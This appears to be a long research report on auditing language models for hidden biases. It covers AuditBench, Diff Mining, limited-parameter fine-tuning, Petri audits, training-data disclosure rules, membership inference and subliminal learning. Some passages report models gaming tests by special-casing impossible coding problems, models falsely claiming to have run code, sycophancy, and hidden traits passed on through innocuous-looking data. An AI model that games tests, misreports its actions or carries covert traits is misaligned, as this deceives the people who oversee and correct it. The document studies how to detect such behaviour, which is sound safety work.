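Both tools helped the investigator find the hidden scepticism about AI regulation. In the group where chat alone had succeeded in one of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder raised this to eight and the activation reader to 14. The autoencoder showed patterns related to AI governance and regulation, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. Two black-box tools succeeded 15 times each.

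Across all the models, white-box tools did worse than the best black-box tools. On the group easiest to audit, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, they lowered it by 3.8 points, and no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Part of the problem was that the investigator, a small Claude model, had trouble turning evidence into a guess. One planted behaviour was to write code that passes the specific tests for an impossible problem without solving it. The autoencoder showed patterns about competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have found it, so these results reflect the investigator's ability as much as the tools.

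A pattern labelled "military threat" may be active while the model reads about cancelled army leave. Any competent reader would connect the two, so the pattern doesn't show that the model gives threats too much weight. The auditor could weaken the pattern and see whether the talks return to the summary. If they do, the pattern influences the choice of facts, but she would still need importance ratings to decide whether the original choice was wrong.

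### Comparing a model with its earlier version

When developers fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples, they can compare it with the version they started from. Diff Mining, a method from Kocher and colleagues, compares the scores that each version gives to every possible next word and doesn't need the activations.

For each word, the auditor subtracts the old score from the new one:

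change = score after fine-tuning − score before

These scores work like log-odds. If the score for "troops" rises by 0.6 and the score for "talks" doesn't change, the odds of "troops" against "talks" as the next word rise by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8.

The auditor runs both versions of the model on about 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, she lists the 100 words whose scores rose most, then counts how often each word made the list over all 30,000 positions. The texts can be unrelated to what the model learned. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, too little to affect what it writes but enough to show up in the count.

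Kocher and colleagues tried this on a public copy of the model with 52 planted biases. Without specifying a suspected bias, they found words related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic". The results depended on the texts they used. Spanish and multilingual texts brought up colour words, which matched a bias about colours in Spanish answers. Maths problems brought up a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor of intelligence briefs should therefore include texts like the reports the system will read.

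A word on the list shows the topic of a bias but not the behaviour itself. "Population" matched a bias towards quoting a country's population in brackets, and "Tech" matched a bias towards urging readers to follow technological progress. Kocher and colleagues could make these matches because they had the list of all 52 biases. An auditor who saw only the word "population" would know where to start looking, but would still have to work out what the model does with populations.

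### Training the model a little further

Another method measures how easily a model picks up a suspected behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a model needs less training to show a tendency openly if it already has it. They train the model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour but adjust only a small random share of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%. The test can't distinguish between models if the share is so small that none of them learns the behaviour or so large that they all do.

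The score compares this restricted training with unrestricted training:

recovered share = behaviour after restricted training / behaviour after full training

The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built from, even though the training examples only resembled the planted behaviours. Kane and colleagues had picked models that clearly showed their planted behaviour, so the remaining AuditBench models might be harder to distinguish.

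Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted, which makes the study more relevant to real audits. An earlier search by other researchers had found prompts that made Alibaba's Qwen3.6 claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues adjusted 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. Google's Gemma 3, which tends to express distress in long conversations, also learned to do so with a smaller share of its parameters adjusted than two models without that tendency.

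The contrast in the Qwen result may also be partly due to developers training models to avoid abuse and drug advice, which could have made those behaviours harder for the model to learn. This is less of a problem for the comparison of Gemma with other models, because all three learned the same behaviour.

An auditor could adapt the method to summaries by training one copy of a model on summaries that leave out diplomacy and another on summaries that leave out military facts. If the first copy changed much faster, that would suggest an existing tendency to neglect diplomacy. But she would have to suspect the tendency first, and she would need permission to train the model, which few outsiders have. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often their method raises false alarms or misses a behaviour.

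### What the AI auditor has been told

The results of automated audits can also depend on the background material the auditor receives. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, a program in which one model invents scenarios to test another and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. They tested four pairs of auditor and target, running about 20 audits per pair in each condition.

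The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. When the auditor could draw on a real software project, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one combination and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, while scores in the other two were already close to the minimum. When the auditor instead received records of the target's behaviour on a related test, scores rose in all four combinations, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

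The records themselves may not have helped much. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor read only the abstract of the paper describing the related test, probably because the abstract gave it ideas for scenarios. The increase disappeared when Slater and colleagues used a different description of reward hacking. They found that neither the records nor the abstract consistently affected sycophancy (supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user) or compliance with harmful instructions.

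Extra material can also draw an auditor's attention away from other problems. In AuditBench, the investigator found the tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 when it could also read summaries of Petri's conversations with the target. But with the summaries, it tested fewer ideas of its own, and it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 runs instead of 60.

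A score from an automated audit depends on the AI auditor and the material it is given, as well as on the model being audited. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model is more biased than an old one should give the AI auditor the same material for both, then repeat the comparison with a second AI auditor. To find as many problems as possible, she should run some audits with extra material and some without.

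### From planted behaviours to real priors

The methods differ in what they require.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Suspect named in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI investigator using chat | ordinary access | no |
| sparse autoencoder or activation reader | the model's activations | no |
| Diff Mining | output scores from the model and an earlier version | no |
| limited-parameter fine-tuning | permission to train the model, examples and a control | yes |

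These methods' success rates on planted behaviours probably overstate how well they would find a real prior. A planted behaviour is narrow and recent, and researchers have the model from before they added it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of the model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged more diffusely. Kocher and colleagues made their task harder by mixing in up to two parts of unrelated text for each part about the target topic, and Diff Mining still beat a rival method. But post-training a commercial assistant changes many things at once.

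A prior from the main body of training text may have no clean baseline. Suppose a model starts from a 30% chance of attack because its training text covered the build-ups that led to war far more than those that didn't. The versions before and after post-training would both start from 30%, so comparing them would show no difference. The comparison can work for a prior that post-training added or changed, as OptimismBench's before-and-after tests showed for consistency gaps. For closed products, though, usually only the developer has the earlier version.

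The investigator may also fail to recognise a prior as strange. Flattery is noticeable in a single answer, but a 56% chance of attack looks reasonable unless the reader knows the base rate. If the investigator's own prior is also 30%, it has no reason to list the figure among its ten guesses. Models from different developers often share errors, so the investigator could easily have the same prior.

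A search that finds nothing is only mildly reassuring. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden tendency, and her method finds such tendencies 58% of the time and never reports one in a model that has none. If she finds nothing, the odds fall to 0.42 to 1, a probability of 30%. With ordinary chat, which finds them 35.5% of the time, the probability falls only to 39%. If real priors are harder to find than planted behaviours, it falls even less.

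Open-ended search still has an advantage over matched pairs, because the auditor doesn't have to think of the right detail first. She might never suspect that a model treats reports differently when they mention a country's population, and a word list from Diff Mining could give her the idea. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search uses a language model to generate candidate details, whereas Diff Mining finds them in changes to the audited model. The auditor can then test each suggestion with matched pairs in the finished product, correcting for the number of tests.

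## What can be learned when the training data is closed?

Behavioural tests such as matched pairs can reveal a hidden prior without access to the training data, but they can't show where the model learned it. Developers of the leading models publish little about their data. Outsiders can sometimes infer whether a model trained on a large collection of texts, but rarely whether it trained on a particular document. Open data would make the source of a prior easier to find, although a model can pick up a preference from data that shows no visible sign of it.

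### What an auditor would do with the data

Training data can suggest which priors to test. If most of a model's training text about a tense border came from one country's newspapers, an auditor would have a reason to swap the two countries in a matched pair. She would still need to run the test, because the model may not have adopted the newspapers' view.

Training data can also help explain a prior that an auditor has already measured. For example, Rickman's matched pairs couldn't show whether Gemma learned to use fewer health terms for women from care notes, from general writing about women or during post-training. Knowing the source would help a developer fix the fault and an auditor predict where else it will appear. A pattern learned from care notes might also affect summaries of hospital records, while one learned from general writing could appear almost anywhere.

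Finally, an auditor can check whether the data already includes the outcome a model is supposed to forecast, which would spoil a test on past events. This is the easiest of these jobs because the auditor knows what to search for.

Training data alone can't show that a prior is wrong, because people may write more about military build-ups that ended in war than about those that didn't.

### What developers disclose

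AI developers' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly comparison. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* describes the whole industry as opaque about training data. Because the index grades how much each company reveals, an auditor can use it to see which companies might answer her questions, but not to find a prior to test.

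The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template for these summaries a "common minimal baseline". Developers use it to describe their public and private datasets, material collected from websites, and any user data or synthetic data, meaning text generated by other models. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older models.

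For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, though some of these companies may have published one since. They found four from smaller developers, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five on 242 measures. The Swiss model family Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency, and Phi-4 did worst, with 33%.

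A summary can score well for transparency without being useful for finding priors. Bria AI scored 87% after stating that it trained only on licensed data, which the template lets a developer describe briefly. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, is more helpful because it describes a dataset based on Polish and EU legal and administrative texts. An auditor could use this to test whether Bielik assumes that Polish or EU rules apply when a document doesn't name a country. But Bielik is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral describing the earlier training.

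California's law, AB 2013, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Under Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets by 1 January 2026 and must do so again before each new release or substantial change. ConductAtlas' *California AB 2013 AI Training Data Transparency* lists the required details, including the data's sources, amount and time period, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. It also lists narrow exceptions for national security.

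| Disclosure | What it gives | What an auditor could test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency Index | a score for each company's openness | nothing directly |
| EU summary | types and sources of data, including synthetic data | assumptions linked to a language, region or named source |
| California summary | sources, amount and period of data | whether the model could have known an outcome |

These disclosures are too coarse to reveal most priors. A complete disclosure could describe a dataset as ten years of world news without revealing that it contains ten reports of troop movements for every report of peace talks. An auditor could suspect that imbalance without the disclosure, and would have to test for it the same way with or without it.

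### Testing for a particular text

Researchers have tried to recover some of this information from the models themselves. Membership inference means testing whether a particular text was in a model's training data. It relies on a small effect of training, which is that a model assigns slightly higher probabilities to the words of a text it has learned from. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens:

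score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gives to the first token, p₂ the probability it gives to the second after reading the first, and so on. A standard legal notice would score highly even if the model had never seen that copy, because its wording is predictable. Stronger tests therefore subtract the score from a reference model that didn't train on the text:

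evidence of membership = score under the audited model − score under the reference model

Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they compared texts from before the model's cutoff date with newer ones, so a test could do well by recognising newer topics, whether or not the model had seen the older texts. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this problem by matching the two groups on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. It tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes, and the best method averaged an AUC of only 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the groups moved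 scores by up to 0.42, so badly chosen comparison texts could greatly distort an auditor's results.

Better methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data help only a little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models on random halves of their datasets. For each text, they compared models trained on it with models that weren't, then checked which group the audited model resembled. Even with 128 reference models for each test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions.

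The main difficulty is that large models train on most texts only once or a few times. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that repetition in ordinary language blurs the distinction between texts inside and outside the training data, since the two may share long passages. For example, a news agency's report may appear on hundreds of websites with small edits, and a model trained on one version has in effect been trained on them all.

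### Why collections are easier than documents

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured the effect of single documents more directly. They repeated a late stage of OLMo 2's training, covering 50 billion tokens, with the same data in the same order except for a few replacements. They made 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source and similar in difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They used the institute's released model, which had not been trained on the added documents, for comparison.

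When the model saw a new document once in training, the average probability of each token rose by about 2%. This effect varied so much between documents that the AUC was only 0.77, even with the twin as the reference. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data, the test caught 3.8% of those in it. An auditor who tested 1,000 documents, 100 of them from the training data, could expect about four correct flags and nine false ones.

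Training on a collection is much easier to detect than training on a single document, because the variation between documents averages out. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection. For the same chance, they needed 14 pairs when the reference model was another run of the same recipe with the data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published version from before this stage of training. Post-training left 89% of the average effect in place.

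These results come from a one-billion-parameter model whose developer had published nearly everything about it. An auditor of a closed product rarely has a close reference model, and many products don't provide token probabilities. She also needs comparable texts that were certainly not in the model's training data. To test whether the model was trained on a state news agency's archive, she could use the agency's unpublished drafts if she could get them. Using its newer articles instead would bring back the problem with dates.

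Another result from the same experiment may be more useful for finding priors. Training on research papers also made similar papers that the researchers had not added to the training data more probable, by about 4% per token. Training on a particular paper raised its probability by a further 2%. The spillover to similar papers is a problem for an author who wants to know whether a developer used his work, but an auditor usually cares more about what kind of text a model learned from than about any single document.

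### Estimating the mixture of sources

An auditor can sometimes estimate the proportions of different kinds of text from the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Many tokenizers start from single characters and repeatedly merge the most common neighbouring pair into a new token. The order of the merges shows which pairs were more common in the text used to build the tokenizer. Some developers publish the ordered list of merges even when they keep the model closed.

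Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tokenizer learned only from English and Spanish. One pair of letters appears 30 times per thousand characters in English and 10 times in Spanish. Another appears 10 times in English and 20 times in Spanish. If the tokenizer merged the first pair earlier, then the first pair was more common in the mixture. With s as the share of English:

30s + 10(1 − s) > 10s + 20(1 − s)

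This gives s > 1/3, so more than a third of the text was English. Thousands of merges each give such a limit, and together the limits can narrow the estimate considerably.

The method works best for categories that differ clearly in spelling or symbols, such as languages or computer code. Reports about diplomacy and reports about troops use nearly the same letter pairs, so the method would hardly distinguish them. The developer may also have built the tokenizer from a different sample of text than the model was trained on. An estimate that 5% of the text was in Arabic would give an auditor a reason to test how the system summarises Arabic sources, but would not show which way the summaries might lean.

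### Tracing an output to its source

Models with open data show what an auditor could do if developers published everything. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches an OLMo model's full training data for passages that match its answer word for word. The data for the largest model covered contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 25,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. The tool searches it in less than five seconds.

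It can do this because the researchers sorted every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it. The tool finds the longest match starting from each point in the answer, then keeps the matches that are long or contain rare words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole exchange. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool found the same words in the training data and gave a link to the original webpage.

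Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The model could have learned the fact from thousands of other documents that word it differently, and might have written the same sentence without the matching one. Common phrases can also match by coincidence. To test whether the document caused the output, researchers would have to retrain the model without it and compare the results, as Banaei and colleagues did for their added documents. Influence functions estimate this effect without retraining, but Liu and colleagues consider them impractical for data of this size.

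Tracing is also poorly suited to hidden priors. When a summary leaves out talks between two governments, it contains no words about them to trace. A 56% estimate of the chance of an attack could rest on patterns across millions of documents, none of which contains that figure.

The same kind of search is better at checking whether a model could have known an outcome. A clear report of the event in the training data would be enough to disqualify a test on that event. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the data may describe the event in other words. Dates alone aren't reliable either. Banaei and colleagues chose most of their documents to be new to OLMo 2, but when they searched its training data, they had to remove 156 documents that shared passages of at least 40 words with it.

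### A preference hidden in numbers

Even complete access to the training data may not reveal where a preference came from. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it produce material such as lists of numbers. They filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than before the training.

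van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher. As a control, they trained other students on lists from a model with no assigned favourite. The effect could be very large. A Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after learning from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. To see whether the numbers gave the preference away, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's lists from the control lists. It scored an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing.

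Their other results varied more. Lists of chess moves also transmitted preferences, but more weakly than numbers did. Google's Gemma showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for both the effect and its limits. Telling the teacher to love owls shifts its internal activations in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student built from the same original model can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour owls. Different models represent owls differently, so a student from another family picks up much less of the preference from the numbers. This fits earlier evidence that the effect occurs mainly when teacher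 and student start from the same model.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect in open models depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of changing the whole model. It disappeared when they trained the whole model, and Blank and colleagues found it only with this kind of limited training too. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13% when the researchers removed them. Nief and colleagues therefore call the effect a fragile artefact. That seems fair for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues found it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's models through a service whose training method isn't public.

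Later work suggests that the effect is broader. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students in five models also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite. An auditor who finds an unexpected preference may therefore be seeing a side effect of a related one. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students acquired a trait from a judge model that only scored their answers, so an auditor would have no text from the judge to read. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between that judge's scores and another judge's, and they couldn't establish any transfer in some other settings.

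None of these experiments shows that a commercial assistant acquired a prior in this way, and they used strong, artificial preferences and students closely related to their teachers. But they do show that someone could read all the training data and still miss a bias in it. They also suggest that an auditor should ask which model wrote the synthetic data and what instructions it had. The EU template helps with the first question because it has fields for the models that produced a developer's synthetic data, but a model's name wouldn't reveal its instructions.

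### Would open data solve the problem?

The case for open data is strongest when the auditor already suspects something. If she wants to know how a corpus treats military build-ups, she can search for documents about them and read a random sample of 400 instead of all 4.6 trillion tokens. If 240 of them describe build-ups that ended in war, the estimated share is 60%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If only 10% of comparable build-ups really ended in war, the imbalance is gross, and she has good reason to test whether the model's prior is too high.

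The size of the corpus is a bigger obstacle when she doesn't know what to look for. A random sample of the documents might contain none about build-ups, and she could search for thousands of other topics without thinking of the one that matters. Automated searches can count words and sort documents by subject, but somebody still has to decide which imbalances are worth investigating.

A count of documents also doesn't measure how much influence each one had. Banaei and colleagues found that documents from early in the training stage they studied kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that stage. Post-training can then change a model's tilt considerably, as OptimismBench's before-and-after tests showed. A model could therefore have a sensible prior despite being trained on a corpus full of wars, or exaggerate threats despite being trained on a balanced one.

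Developers could help with this by publishing their post-training data as well, which is far smaller. For the OLMo model that Liu and colleagues describe, it contains 1.7 million documents, compared with about 3.1 billion from the main stage of training. Some of it is pairs of answers with the better one labeled. If an auditor had found that the finished model tends to leave out diplomacy, she could check whether the preferred summaries do so more often than the rejected ones. If they do, the pairs are a likely source of the bias.

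To confirm that the suspected training data caused a behaviour, an auditor would have to change that data, train a second copy of the model on the changed version and run the same behavioural tests on both models. Banaei and colleagues showed that this can be done for one late stage of a small open model's training. For a large commercial model, usually only the developer has the data and computing power to do it.
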